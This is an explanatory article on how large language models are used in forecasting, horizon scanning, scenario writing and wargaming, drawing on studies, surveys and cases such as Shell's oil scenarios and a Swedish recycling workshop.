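# Large language models in forecasting, scenario planning and wargaming

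## Forecasts, scenarios and wargames, and where language models enter

People use forecasting, scenario planning and wargaming to prepare for decisions about the future. A forecaster estimates the probability of an event. A scenario planner describes several ways the world could develop, so that an organisation can prepare for more than one. A wargame designer gives people roles in a conflict or crisis and has them deal with the results of their decisions. Governments, companies and armed forces have used all three methods for decades, and in the last few years they have begun to use large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, for parts of the work.

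### What each method is for

A forecast is a probability given to an outcome that somebody can later check, for instance a 70% chance that a named central bank cuts its main rate by 30 June. The date and the wording matter, because without them nobody can settle afterwards whether the thing happened. Once it has been settled, the forecast gets a score. The usual one is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability *p* and the outcome *o* (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over *N* questions:

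Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*p* − *o*)²

Lower scores are better. The 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the bank cuts and 0.49 if it holds, while a forecaster who answers 50% to every question always scores 0.25. One question reveals very little about skill, since a good forecaster's 70% forecasts should miss three times in ten, so tournaments average scores over many questions. People with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in such tournaments are called superforecasters. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, calls the top forecasters it selects "Pros". Some questions call for a conditional forecast, the probability of one event given that another happens, which can be scored directly only if the condition is met.

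Scenario planning is part of the wider practice of strategic foresight, which the European Commission's *What is strategic foresight?* defines as "a systematic and collaborative way of analysing different possible futures". A scenario is a plausible, internally consistent account of how the future could unfold, written to help people prepare for the future rather than predict it. Scenarios are therefore not scored for accuracy, and one that never came true may still have been useful if it helped a board notice a weakness in its plans. Planners build scenarios from drivers, the factors that shape the future of the matter under study (such as energy prices or an alliance), and weak signals, early and ambiguous signs of a change that may later become important. They often arrange the drivers in a morphological box, a table with one driver per row and its possible states along the row. Picking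 one state from each row gives the skeleton of a scenario. Five drivers with three states each allow 3⁵ = 243 skeletons, many of them contradictory or nearly identical, so most of the skill lies in choosing among them.

In a wargame, players read a situation and decide what to do. An adjudicator then determines what each move achieves, and the players face the new situation. A facilitator briefs the players, keeps time, introduces events and leads the discussion afterwards. The game produces a record of how particular people chose under pressure and the reasons they gave. This record is poor evidence about who would win a real war, because a single game follows only one path, and different players might have taken another from the first turn.

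Pérez-Ortiz (2024), in *From Prediction to Foresight*, warns that the methods can conflict, because a prediction offers one fixed future, which leaves less room for shaping it, and a forecast that enough people believe can help bring about what it predicts. Forecasts can also eventually be checked against what happened, which is seldom possible for wargames and not possible for scenarios. This is a large part of why researchers have tested language models' forecasts much more thoroughly than their work on scenarios and wargames.

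### Shell's oil scenarios

The oil company Shell is the standard example of scenario planning, and the fullest account is *Scenarios* by Pierre Wack (1985), the economist who led the work. According to Wack, Shell planned from 1965 with a system that looked six years ahead and assumed the future would bring more of the same. Longer-range studies then suggested that spare capacity in crude oil would soon vanish, that the Middle East would become the supplier that balanced the market, and that producers there would have good reason to hold oil back. In 1971 Shell began to try scenarios alongside the old system.

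The first attempts fell flat. Planners at Shell's French company crossed two obvious uncertainties, the supply of natural gas and the liberalisation of the French oil market, and got four scenarios that helped nobody decide anything. A first set for the whole group had the same fate, although it covered a wide span of futures and each scenario in it was internally consistent. Top management could do nothing with it. (This is worth remembering when a language model produces four tidy, consistent scenarios in a minute.)

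Wack's team asked what each oil producer would do in its own interest. They sorted the countries by the size of their reserves and by their ability to spend oil money usefully, and found none with plenty of both. The countries that could pump far more oil had little use for the revenue. The team therefore came to see a squeeze on supply as a predetermined element rather than one uncertainty among several. Wack uses this term for something already under way whose consequences have yet to arrive, as when heavy rain in the upper Ganges basin means high water at Benares some days later.

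In September 1972 the team showed top management two families of scenarios. In the A family, the oil supply was disrupted when a price agreement came up for renegotiation in 1975, and the scenarios differed in how the world responded. The B family described futures with enough oil, mainly to show managers how much they would have to believe to keep their existing outlook. One B scenario required what the team called three miracles: huge finds everywhere, producers happy to exchange oil for money they could not spend, and no war or accident in a market without spare capacity. Shell's exploration staff put the chance of such finds at 30% in each oil province, and thought the chance of finding them in every province was very small. If there were only three provinces and the outcomes were independent, the joint chance would be 0.3³, or under 3%.

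Shell's A family of scenarios placed the disruption in 1975, but the oil embargo came in the autumn of 1973. The scenarios worked better as preparation than as a forecast, because managers had already thought about a world in which producers set the terms. Shell's kind of scenario planning "has never really been about predicting the future", according to a history in Harvard Business Review (2013).

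The scenarios' effect on Shell's decisions is less certain than the legend suggests. Looking back after four decades, Shell (2013) described its decision makers as mentally prepared because they had already imagined the worst. Wack estimates that in the months after the 1972 presentation, no more than a third of the company's critical decision centres were acting on the scenarios. He reports more success with a 1973 set that addressed managers' deepest concerns, though he concedes that the events of October convinced the remaining doubters. Insiders wrote these accounts long afterwards, and no one can know what Shell would have done without the exercise.

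### Models, prompts, retrieval and agents

A large language model (a "model" from here on) is a system trained on large amounts of text that produces text in reply to a prompt. The prompt is everything a user or a program gives the model, including the instruction, the background, the question and sometimes the form the answer should take. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next word of a passage, and a program adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve the prediction. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) notes that, surprisingly, abilities that resemble reasoning and abstraction appear to emerge during this process.

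Predicting the next word is different from forecasting an event. When a model replies "35%" to a question about an election, it has generated that figure as text. Only scoring many of its forecasts against outcomes can show whether events it rates at 35% happen about 35% of the time.

The training text also stops at some date, so the model has no information about later events. Retrieval can supply it. A program searches the news or a store of documents and adds what it finds to the prompt. An agent is a model that uses tools in a loop. It writes a search query or some code, receives the result and chooses the next step until the task is done. A forecasting system combines one or more models with steps for search, reasoning, aggregation and correction to produce forecasts.

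Waiting for events to test forecasts is slow, so researchers often run a backtest, which uses questions whose answers they already know and try to hide from the model. If an answer appears in the training text or in an article the search retrieved, the model can repeat it instead of forecasting. This is called leakage, and it can make a bad forecaster look very good.

### From question to decision

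A full exercise starts with a question and moves through drivers, scenarios, probabilities and a wargame to a decision. Few organisations go through every step in that order, and Wack describes no wargame at Shell. But the order helps show what people used to do at each step and what they now ask a model to do.

The first step is to choose the question and decide how far ahead to look. Shell's planners, after some debate, extended their horizon from six years to fifteen. Today an analyst may give a language model a vague worry, such as "are we too exposed to one supplier?", and ask for ten precise questions with dates.

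Analysts have searched for drivers through reading, interviews and workshops. The European Commission describes horizon scanning as the systematic identification of weak signals, trends and disruptions, which analysts then cluster into key issues. The work is slow and involves a lot of text, so it is an obvious use for a language model. Analysts give the model the documents and instruct it to extract the signals, group them and name each group.

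In scenario planning, a workshop group used to choose the combinations of states, and one or two people wrote them up as stories. A language model can now propose the rows and states of the morphological box, draft the stories and look for contradictions between them.

Probabilities came from individual experts or panels. In a Delphi exercise, for example, experts give their views anonymously, see a summary of what the others think and revise over several rounds. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a newer variant in which generative models support the search for consensus, which might shorten the process and keep more experts from dropping out. People still make the estimates in this variant, whereas in a forecasting system the model estimates the probability itself, using the question and retrieved news.

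Wargames have needed more people than forecasts or scenarios: players for each side, experienced adjudicators, a facilitator and someone to write the background papers. Wack's team did a simpler version at their desks by putting themselves in the place of each oil producer. Wack writes of Iran's likely move from higher output to higher prices, "If we were Iranian, we would behave the same way." Designers now use a model to play a whole government, turn after turn, or to adjudicate, and several armed forces have programmes for this. But wargames were meant to show how people decide, so using a model as a player changes what can be learned from them.

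The decision comes last. Shell had its larger operating companies test their existing strategies against two of the A scenarios, with one of the more hopeful B scenarios as a check. A staff officer or strategist can now give a language model the results of the whole exercise and ask for two pages with options, and the minister or the board may read nothing else. Each step feeds the next, so if the list of drivers left something out, the scenarios and the game will lack it too, unless someone who knows the subject notices and puts it back.

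### Who uses models, and for what

The best count so far is a mid-2025 survey by the OECD and the World Economic Forum of 167 foresight experts in 55 countries. *AI in Strategic Foresight* (World Economic Forum, 2025) reports that two-thirds of them already used AI in their work. The questions were about AI in general, but respondents most often named Copilot, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, so the answers are largely about language models. About half relied on off-the-shelf tools, 12% on customised ones and 32% on a mixture.

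Among the users, 69% applied AI to trend analysis or clustering, 63% to scenario development and 60% to horizon scanning. These tasks all come early in the sequence. The survey did not list wargaming as an answer, so it has no figure for it.

The report sorts respondents' use of AI into levels. Most were at the lowest, where AI gathers and summarises material for human experts and speeds up the work by about 10 to 15%. Some used it to suggest scenarios and stress-test ideas people had already had. A very few had built it into the whole process, with their own tools and in some cases agents that continuously collect and sort signals.

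Users most often named saving time as a benefit (39%), followed by data processing (17%), new ideas (12%) and scenario development (10%). Only 7% named better quality or scope. Output quality was the most common concern, at 30%, with complaints of shallow, unoriginal or invented material. Another 12% named the opacity of the tools, which forces people to check so much that the exercise turns into an audit, and 10% named bias from sources that are mostly Western, historical and in English. Some respondents added that AI struggles with improbable signals and disruptions because it draws on existing knowledge. This limitation matters because most AI users in the profession apply it to horizon scanning.

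These numbers warrant some caution. The respondents came from three professional networks, two of them convened by the OECD and the Forum themselves. The report gives no response rate, and people interested in AI may well have been more likely to answer. Two-thirds of 167 is about 110 people, so the groups are small once the report splits them by sector. The time savings are self-reported, not measured. The report also found that 43% of those with experience of AI called it essential or highly useful, against 16% of those without, and concluded that experience makes people see AI as more useful. That may be true, but people who find a tool useless tend to stop using it, which would produce the same gap.

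More recent work contains little data on how many organisations have adopted models. Backler, Iny and Turner (2026), in *What Companies that Excel at Strategic Foresight Do Differently*, surveyed 500 organisations and found that the leading ones combine systematic, data- and AI-enabled processes with attention to opportunities as well as risks. The BCG Henderson Institute, which is part of a consultancy, ran the survey and relied on organisations' own reports to identify the successful ones. The survey does not show whether AI improved their foresight or whether well-run companies simply buy more of everything, including AI.

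Adoption figures also count people as users regardless of what they do with the answers. Zoccarato, Toletti and Lettieri (2025), in *Envisioning the Future Using Generative AI*, studied innovation managers who worked on scenarios with ChatGPT. They found that some delegated the task to it entirely, some used it to confirm what they already believed, and others looked things up and did the thinking themselves.

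## Finding drivers of change and early signals

An analyst can get a list of drivers from a language model in two ways. She can ask the model to brainstorm from what it learned in training, or she can give it new documents and ask which of them contain signs of change. Brainstorming takes minutes, but it can't find anything that happened after the training text ends. Scanning documents can pick up last week's news, but only from sources that somebody thought to search. The two are easy to confuse because a model without search will still answer a request for "emerging signals", and its answer reads like the result of a scan.

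### Brainstorming drivers

The work starts with framing: whose decision it is, how far ahead to look and what would count as a change. Miles, Wakimoto and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Horizon Scanning for Infectious Diseases*, leave this step mainly to people, because it involves choosing between goals and values. They also give an example of what happens when the question is loose. In April 2024 they asked Microsoft's Copilot for "the range of weak signals that can provide early warning of disease outbreaks", and followed up with "Can you talk of different types of weak signals?" The answer included:

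- syndromic surveillance, such as a rise in fever-related visits to emergency departments
- social media trends, such as hashtags that mention symptoms
- environmental changes, such as a sudden increase in mosquitoes
- animal behaviour, such as bird die-offs or mass strandings

All of this is sound, but a public health officer would already know it. The items are places to look for signals, and none includes a specific disease, location or date. A further question about how an outbreak might spread produced nearly the same list.

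A tighter prompt names the decision and takes one category at a time. For a hospital's buying department it might read:

> We buy medicines for a 400-bed hospital in northern Portugal. List eight political developments that could change what we can buy by 2036. For each, give two or three states it could be in by then, explain in one sentence how it would affect what we can buy, and name something we could observe within a year if it had begun. Leave out anything that would apply equally to any hospital.

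The analyst then repeats the prompt for social, technological, economic and environmental developments. (Foresight practitioners call this set STEEP, or PESTEL once they add legal developments.) She enters the states in the rows of a morphological box and later scans for the observable signs.

Going category by category matters because models don't spread their ideas evenly. In *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks*, Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues (2026) asked three models what could follow from four AI products: a chatbot companion, a talking toy, a "griefbot" that imitates a dead relative, and an imagined app that matches people who want to die with assisted-dying providers. They used the Futures Wheel, a brainstorming method in which people start from one event, ask what happens next, and repeat the question for each answer over three rounds. Social consequences dominated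 the answers from all three models, and environmental ones were almost absent. Separate prompts for each category should fill such gaps, although a quota of eight items can also lead models to pad their lists.

For the main experiment, Fröhling and colleagues ran six copies of GPT-4.1 mini in parallel and gave each a one-word attitude to AI, from "alarmed" to "enthusiastic". An average run produced 86 consequences for the toy and 110 for the griefbot. The model sorted these into risks and benefits. A second model then removed duplicates, which left 27 distinct risks for the toy and 47 for the griefbot.

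Duplicates can be hard to remove. A common method uses embeddings, which are long lists of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. A program creates one for each item and then measures the similarity of each pair on a scale where 1 means practically identical. Somebody has to set the threshold for merging, and different ideas are merged if it is too low, while the same idea appears several times if it is too high. Fröhling and colleagues had a model compare the items instead, and in one run it removed only two of 27. Their published list of 21 risks for the chatbot companion still has separate entries for declining mental health that burdens healthcare, mental health emergencies that burden healthcare, and worsening physical and mental health that burdens healthcare. Most planners would call that one driver, so the length of a model's list is a poor guide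 to how many different drivers it contains.

Clustering groups related items under a common heading and works in much the same way, but with a looser threshold. A model can propose the headings, but a person should check that each cluster is a driver with a single direction of change, such as "hospitals compete for fewer nurses", and not just a topic, such as "healthcare".

The last step is to rank the drivers. Scenario planners usually rate each one for impact and uncertainty. Drivers with high impact and high uncertainty distinguish one scenario from another. Those with high impact and little uncertainty, which Wack called predetermined elements, belong in every scenario. Risk managers instead rank by impact and likelihood, and a model told only to "rank by importance" may use either method.

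People also find ranking hard. Fröhling and colleagues asked seven senior specialists to rate the likelihood and impact of the risks the models had listed. They rated between 33% and 79% of the risks as both likely and serious, depending on the specialist and the product. A shortlist that keeps most of the long list isn't much use, and the simple fix is to let each person choose only a fixed number of risks.

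### Model lists beside people's lists

The same study compared the risks the models identified with those identified by 42 domain experts and 42 lay people, who worked through the Futures Wheel individually on a screen. Some of them could ask an AI for suggestions. Without AI, the experts came up with 7 to 17 distinct risks per product and the lay people with 14 to 20. With AI, the experts came up with 23 to 32, about as many as the models.

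Other experts then rated the risks without knowing where they came from. They judged 93% of the risks the models proposed to be systemic, meaning the harm would spread widely through society. In the lists people made unaided, the share was between 12% and 43%, except for one list where it was 100%. The raters found the risks people proposed less novel than the models', but more likely and more severe.

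I would somewhat discount the models' seemingly clear advantage in breadth, because the prompts told them to produce systemic consequences and the raters also worked from a definition of systemic risk. The definition in the prompts was adapted from guidance on the EU's AI Act.

The people worked alone, though foresight is normally group work. One set of experts rated the models' lists, and a different set rated the people's.

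The leaders' comments are more useful than the scores. The leaders found the lists broad, and one said, "There were a few risks that I never thought about in this way". They rejected about a quarter of the items as not systemic, often because they were generic ("Data breaches happen all the time"), and added 19 risks that the models had missed. One asked what happens if a child tells the toy that somebody is hurting them, and whether a school or the police would ever hear of it. Another pointed out that people may ask a griefbot how to arrange the funeral, a job that families and religious communities used to do. The models wrote about collapsing institutions and rising compliance costs but missed risks that people who have worked with children or the bereaved would think of early on.

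### Scanning new documents

Before looking for signals in a scan, the analyst searches for documents and decides which are worth reading. *Horizon Scans can be accelerated using novel information retrieval and artificial intelligence* (Schmidt, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) describes two tools for this at the NIHR Innovation Observatory, a centre at Newcastle University that watches for new medicines and medical technologies.

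The first tool, SCANAR, retrieves articles without using a language model. The analyst uploads a file with one search query per line, and the program sends each query to Google News and collects up to 100 results. When several queries return the same article, it keeps one copy and counts the repeats. It then sorts the articles by how high Google placed them, and breaks ties in favour of those that more queries found. Analysts used to do this by copying and pasting, and kept no record of what they had rejected.

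With the second tool, AIDOC, the analyst marks a few documents as relevant, and the program uses embeddings to move similar ones to the top of the list. The analyst then reads and marks some of those, and the program sorts again. In one version, a large language model also reads each document and answers yes or no to a prompt that contains the inclusion criteria, and a yes moves the document up the list.

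Judging such a tool takes two measures. Suppose four documents in a pile matter, and the tool picks out ten, of which two are among the four. Precision is the share of its picks that are right, 2/10 or 20%. Recall is the share of the right ones that it found, 2/4 or 50%. F1 combines them, and is low whenever either one is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.2 × 0.5 / 0.7 ≈ 29%

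Scanners mostly care about recall, since an irrelevant article costs a minute and a missed one may cost a great deal more.

### What scanning tools save in health research

Schmidt and colleagues replayed 12 finished horizon scans and four sets of papers from systematic reviews, and measured how much reading an analyst could have skipped and still found 95% of the relevant documents. The standard measure subtracts 5 percentage points from the share skipped, because someone who reads 95% of the documents in random order will also find about 95% of the relevant ones. An analyst who reaches the 95% target after reading 450 of 1,000 documents has skipped 55%, which counts as a saving of 50%.

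The headline saving is about 65% with the language model and 62% without it, so the model added little on average. Across all 16 sets, including those where the tool failed, the average saving was 50% on the standard measure and 60% on a version that adjusts for the number of relevant documents.

These savings are theoretical, because during a real scan nobody knows how many relevant documents are left or when they have found 95% of them. Schmidt and colleagues added a statistical rule for deciding when it is probably safe to stop. With its standard setting, the rule met the 95% target on every dataset, but the saving fell to 20%. This is the better figure for planning, and it is fairly close to the speed-up that foresight experts reported in the World Economic Forum's survey.

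The tool did no better than random order on a set of trial records about rare diseases, because the analysts had needed information from outside the records to decide. On a set of news articles about quantum technology in health, the basic version saved nothing. Adding the language model raised the saving to 29%, and the saving rose to 50% when the researchers removed the vaguest and most distant items from the list of relevant articles. So the tool had most trouble with early, ambiguous signs of change, which horizon scans are meant to find.

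A single analyst had made the original choices in each scan, as is normal in this work, so the tests measure agreement with that analyst. They don't show whether the analyst was right about what would matter.

### BackTrend: signals that later mattered

*BackTrend* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI systems could identify early signals of research topics that had become prominent by 2024. It worked backwards from those topics to find the signals, then asked AI systems to name those signals using only evidence from before 2024.

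All 25 topics are in artificial intelligence and machine learning, and come from a single report by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. For each topic, the researchers collected papers from 2019 to 2024, about 278,000 in total. They used a language model to extract two types of candidate signals, research problems and methods for solving them, from the 2019 to 2023 abstracts. After merging near-duplicates, they had more than 133,000 candidates.

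They then calculated each candidate's share of the topic's papers in each year. A candidate passed if its share had stayed low before growing roughly exponentially, had held up until 2023, and in 2024 reached at least 1.2 times its earlier peak. For 2024 they counted papers that cited the candidate's early papers, because research directions often change names as they mature. The share for "retrieval-augmented language models", for example, was 3% of its 2023 level in 2019, rose every year, and reached almost three times its 2023 level in 2024. Of the 125 candidates that passed, two researchers on the team kept 66 after checking them all. Seven of the 25 topics ended up with no signal.

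Zhou and colleagues tested seven systems: three large models that answered from memory, two smaller models that received 50 retrieved papers, and two agents that ran their own searches. They gave each system the name of the topic and the period, and asked for at least ten signals, with the most confident first. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, judged the matches, and two of the researchers also judged them by hand.

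DeepSeek-R1, which answered from memory, had the highest F1 score, at 10.1%. The other six systems scored between 4.4% and 6.6%. The human judges' scores were similar, from 5% to 9%. All seven systems did better on research problems than on methods.

The F1 scores understate how well the systems did. There were only 2.2 correct signals on average for each topic and type, so a system that listed ten and found every correct one would have a precision of 22% and an F1 of about 36%, if each match counts once. A fairer measure is the share of the 66 signals that appeared in a system's top ten answers, which was 18.5% for the best system.

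The researchers sorted the misses of one model, GPT-5.4, into four kinds of error:

| Error | Topic | Signals on the reference list | What GPT-5.4 named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic drift: a neighbouring problem | Trustworthy AI | Measuring people's trust in AI; relying on AI appropriately | Robustness to unfamiliar data; how well a model's confidence fits its accuracy |
| Wrong level of detail | Attention mechanisms in image-recognition networks | Whole families of network design | Small variants of one component |
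| Near-miss in wording: same vocabulary, different idea | Masked language models, trained by hiding words | Models that combine images and text; prompt tuning | Other ways of hiding words in training |
| Poor coverage: part of the answer | Machine unlearning, or making a model forget data | Unlearning in federated systems and in graph data | The federated case, in ninth place; nothing on graphs |

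More searching helped up to a point. One agent's top ten included 6.6% of the signals with no search, 16.6% with three rounds and 18.2% with eight, but only 10.4% when it could search as often as it liked. The smaller models generally did better with 50 papers than with ten, but the gains were small and uneven. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the systems have trouble telling real precursors from lookalikes, and that more evidence doesn't solve this.

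The test was easier than real scanning in two ways. The systems had been trained on text written after 2023, and the instruction to ignore it may not have worked, which could have raised their scores. They were also given the topic that was going to matter, which people doing real scanning never know in advance.

In other ways BackTrend was strict. An answer counted only if it named the same specific research topic as the reference list, and closely related topics got no credit. When two of the researchers reviewed 100 rejected answers without seeing the list, one found 57% plausible as early signals and the other 49%. The list is also based on publication counts, which can be a poor measure of importance. One method for training image networks grew to 11% of its topic's papers by 2023, but its share of that topic collapsed in 2024 because researchers had started applying it to a newer type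 of network instead. A sharp observer in 2023 would have named this method, and the answer would have counted as wrong. Political and social signals often don't show up in publication counts, so the scores may not carry over to them.

Every system produced a list even for the seven topics with no signals, with six items on average. This result doesn't depend on the matching. A planner who asks a model for ten weak signals will get ten, whether or not any exist, and about half will look reasonable to a specialist. The planner can use the list to decide what to investigate, but it is a poor guide to which items will matter.

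### Do models keep having the same ideas?

A useful list of drivers needs variety, and there is some evidence that models don't provide enough of it. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave models 100 open-ended requests based on what real chatbot users had asked, and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. They measured similarity with embeddings and found that a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models from the same family gave identical answers when asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth.

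*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that these numbers prove less than they seem to. Two answers to the same request share a subject and a format, so they will look similar even when their ideas differ. Among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% still scored above 0.8. The original answers passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so subject and format don't explain all of the similarity. But neither team measured how similar people's answers to the same requests would be, so this work doesn't show whether models are more repetitive than people.

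They re-ran one example by asking 15 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. About 80% of the 750 answers compared time to a river. The models also made 36 other comparisons, but most of these appeared only in answers that offered several metaphors at once. Neither study tested whether the same pattern holds for drivers of change. If it does, an analyst will get more variety from one request for 30 drivers than from 30 requests for one.

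Models can also favour fashionable ideas. Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026), in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*, had models choose between two options in each of seven common business dilemmas. The models mostly chose to stand out rather than compete on standard products, to use AI to help workers rather than replace them, and to put the long term ahead of the short term. Levina (2026) reports that across thousands of simulations the models picked the same strategies almost regardless of the company's situation. A detailed description of the company reduced the bias only modestly, according to a summary in the University of Duisburg-Essen's *AI Strategy Consulting*.

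That experiment was about advice, but ranking drivers requires the same kind of judgement. A model with this bias could rank "AI transformation" above the state of a firm's main supplier just because more people have written about it.

### Getting more variety

Changing the prompt is the easiest way to get more varied answers and has the best evidence. Schaeffer and colleagues found that it reliably increased the measured variety of answers. In the study by Fröhling and colleagues, more than 90% of the final consequences were risks until the researchers gave the copies of the model different attitudes. The optimistic copies then produced more benefits. However, the mix of subjects hardly changed from run to run, so assigning attitudes does not replace prompting by category. After about 20 runs, further repetition produced almost no new ideas.

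Using several models may be a weaker remedy than people expect. Jiang and colleagues warn that models with similar training may not add real diversity, and all three models that Fröhling and colleagues tried had the same blind spot for the environment. Such a gap matters more when many organisations rely on the same few models. A second model is still worth using, provided the analyst judges it by the number of new drivers it adds rather than the length of its list.

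Many facilitators would have people write their own lists before seeing the model's, but none of these studies tested this. The leaders who added 19 risks had already read the model's list, so nobody knows what they would have written without it. Some of them liked not having to start from a blank page. But seeing a list first also influences what the group discusses, while writing first gives the group a record of what it knew beforehand. Half an hour is usually enough for this, and the group can then use the model's list to look for what their own lists left out.

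## Writing scenarios and checking them for consistency and variety

To turn a list of drivers into a scenario, somebody has to pick a state for each driver, work out how those states could come about together, and write the result up as a story that a board or ministry can use. A language model can write the story in seconds, and it will usually read well. It is harder to tell whether the story is useful, so it helps to decide what makes a scenario good before reading one.

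### What makes a good scenario

Few researchers have worked on how to judge a scenario's quality, as Curnin, Brooks and Brooks (2025), in *The Scenario Quality Assessment Method*, point out. Practitioners do broadly agree on what to look for. Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi (2026), in *Polyscene*, take five criteria from the literature, mostly in the version of the scenario planner Ian Wilson:

- A plausible scenario could happen, though it need not be likely.
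- An internally consistent scenario has no parts that contradict each other.
- A relevant scenario bears on the decision the organisation has to make.
- A challenging scenario departs from what the organisation expects.
- The scenarios in a set should be different from one another in structure, and not just better and worse versions of the same future.

Meeting one criterion can make another harder to meet. A scenario that stays close to the present is easy to believe but challenges nobody. A consistent set of scenarios can still be useless to managers, as Shell's first company-wide set was. Fluent writing also hides problems. A detailed account feels more believable than a bare one, although each added detail makes it less probable. A smooth paragraph can join two conditions that could hardly occur together.

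### From drivers to a tested strategy

Some planners take two of the drivers they have ranked, give each two states and cross them, which produces four scenarios but leaves out the other drivers. Others keep more drivers in a morphological box and choose a few of the many combinations by hand. Either way, people choose the states before anyone writes a prompt, and that choice determines most of what the story can contain.

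The prompt then gives the model the chosen states, the place, the year and the organisation the story is for. The analyst should check that every chosen state appears in the draft, because models sometimes drop one that doesn't fit the tone. She should also mark whatever the model added. Then she can ask for the strongest reasons why this future could not happen, and repair or discard the story. *AI‐assisted scenario generation for strategic planning* (Spaniol and Rowland, 2023) describes ChatGPT's output as base material that a scenario writer still has to develop.

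Last, the team asks how its existing strategy would fare in each scenario. A plan that works in only one of four scenarios depends on that future happening. The team may still choose that plan, but it will know what has to go right and what to watch for.

### A recycling workshop in Sweden

An unusually well-documented case comes from Borås, a Swedish city whose municipal energy and environmental company wanted to plan its future recycling system. Persson, Amann and colleagues, in *Co-Creating the Future with AI* (2026), describe a one-day workshop that they ran with ten of the company's managers. Most of the researchers work at RISE, Sweden's state research institutes. They arranged trends from an earlier workshop in a morphological box with seven rows:

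| Driver | Possible states |
|---|---|
| Product design | Cleaner and simpler materials; more complex materials |
| Reuse | Increased; limited |
| Sorting | Simple at source with more sorting afterwards; complex at source with less afterwards |
| Digital tracking | For most products; for only a few |
| Recycling | As much material as possible; mostly burning for energy |
| Who manages waste | Individuals; producers and private firms; the public sector |
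| Energy | Abundant and cheap; uncertain with volatile prices; scarce and expensive |

Five rows have two states and two have three, so the box allows 2⁵ × 3² = 288 combinations, of which the workshop used four.

The researchers had prepared two stories with ChatGPT 3.5, *The circular evolution* and *Waiting for action*. The managers split into two groups, and each group read one story and discussed which new capabilities the company would need in that future and which it could neglect. Each group then picked one state from every row of the box and named its combination. A facilitator entered the states into ChatGPT with the instruction "Write a future scenario for recycling given this information", and added a line or two about the supply of materials, which the box doesn't cover. After further prompts to sharpen the drafts, the groups discussed the new stories in the same way.

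In one group's scenario, *EU's most sustainable circular city*, public bodies manage waste, energy is plentiful and chemical recycling has become common. In the other group's scenario, *Tough match*, private firms are in charge, sorting is complicated, electricity prices fluctuate, and companies compete to extract the last valuable raw materials.

Comparing the prompts with the stories reveals two problems. The prompt for *Tough match* included increased reuse and the statement that materials and products "are recycled to the greatest extent possible". The published story omits both of these positive states and is gloomy, describing recycling as harder and less efficient. ChatGPT also gave private management of waste opposite effects in two stories. In *The circular evolution*, private firms treat waste as a resource and adapt their business models, while in *Tough match* coordination breaks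 down. Either could happen, but neither story explains why. Similarly, ChatGPT presented as good news a development that some of the managers thought was bad, and this started a discussion.

A more demanding prompt might catch such problems earlier:

> Here are seven facts about recycling in Borås in 2045. All seven must be true at the end of the story. Describe the events that led to them, with dates, and say who acted and why. Do not decide whether this future is good or bad. Then list any two facts that seem to conflict, and explain what allowed both to be true.

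The scenarios also varied less than the 288 possible combinations allowed. The researchers' two scenarios differ in all seven rows, but the managers' two match in four: complex products, more reuse, digital tracking of most products and as much recycling as possible. This overlap affected the strategy. When the managers discussed their own scenarios, they concluded that the company should put less emphasis on producing energy and burning waste, as would be expected when both scenarios assumed as much recycling as possible. Only *Waiting for action*, one of the researchers' scenarios, is a real test of that conclusion.

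Six of the ten managers answered a survey in the following weeks. On a scale from 1 to 5, they gave an average of 4.0 to the statement that the workshop had offered new perspectives and 4.3 to the statement that ChatGPT had added value. They rated their sense of ownership over the scenario 3.8 on average and the clarity of the method 3.5. Three of the six thought their own group's scenario captured the future best. Persson and colleagues take this as a sign that making a scenario doesn't bias people towards it, but six answers are far too few to support that conclusion. With four scenarios to choose from, unbiased managers would pick their own group's about a quarter of the time, and a sample this small can't reliably distinguish that rate from the observed half.

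The workshop shows that the method is workable. Managers who were new to foresight picked the states, had readable stories the same day and used them for a serious discussion. The workshop can't show that ChatGPT improved the scenarios or the discussion, because no group worked without it. ChatGPT 3.5 was also far weaker than the models of late 2026. A newer model might well have kept every state in *Tough match*, but it would have been given the same two combinations of states.

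### Other ways to divide the work

Two foresight specialists at the OECD went further and let the model propose most of the content. They needed scenarios for internal strategy meetings and had, in their words, minutes rather than weeks. The OECD's *Instant Scenarios* (2023) sets out the seven prompts they used. The first describes the organisation, the players it deals with directly and the outside factors it can't control, such as elections. The next three ask for the organisation's objectives, changes among the players that could disrupt those objectives, and surprising changes in the wider world. The fifth asks for four contrasting stories with catchy names, and the last two ask for strategic questions and a summary table. After each answer, the user corrects the model and adds their own signals.

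The prompts have the model propose the objectives and the changes, which determine what the stories can be about, so the article's summary, "AI writes for you; it doesn't think for you," isn't quite right. The article sensibly warns that the method is meant for experienced futurists, and that its results suit informal discussion among critical colleagues but need thorough review before official publication. The two specialists had spent about half of their time mapping the organisation's situation before they used AI.

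In *A Faster Way to Build Scenarios That Yield Strategic Insight*, an article for MIT Sloan Management Review, Ramirez, Lang and colleagues start from the "ghost scenario", their term for managers' existing, often unstated assumptions about the future that underlie a company's present strategy. At Fazer, a Finnish food company, the strategy team interviewed senior managers and listed 15 such assumptions. Twenty senior staff then spent two days on eight of them in March 2024. Within two months of starting, the team had about six futures, and it later dropped a few as not distinctive or relevant enough. In one of the futures, measures against climate change failed and the crops that Fazer depends on suffered. Until then, the team had seen climate change mainly as a matter of cutting emissions.

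The British subsidiary of Unum, an insurer that provides employee benefits, settled on two assumptions, one about whether AI would mostly replace jobs or create skilled ones, and the other about how far the government would intervene, especially in the labour market. Workshop groups received cards with opposing claims and had to map a sequence of events leading to 2040. A language model was used only after that, to turn the ghost scenario and three alternatives into narratives, which the strategy team also made into three-minute videos.

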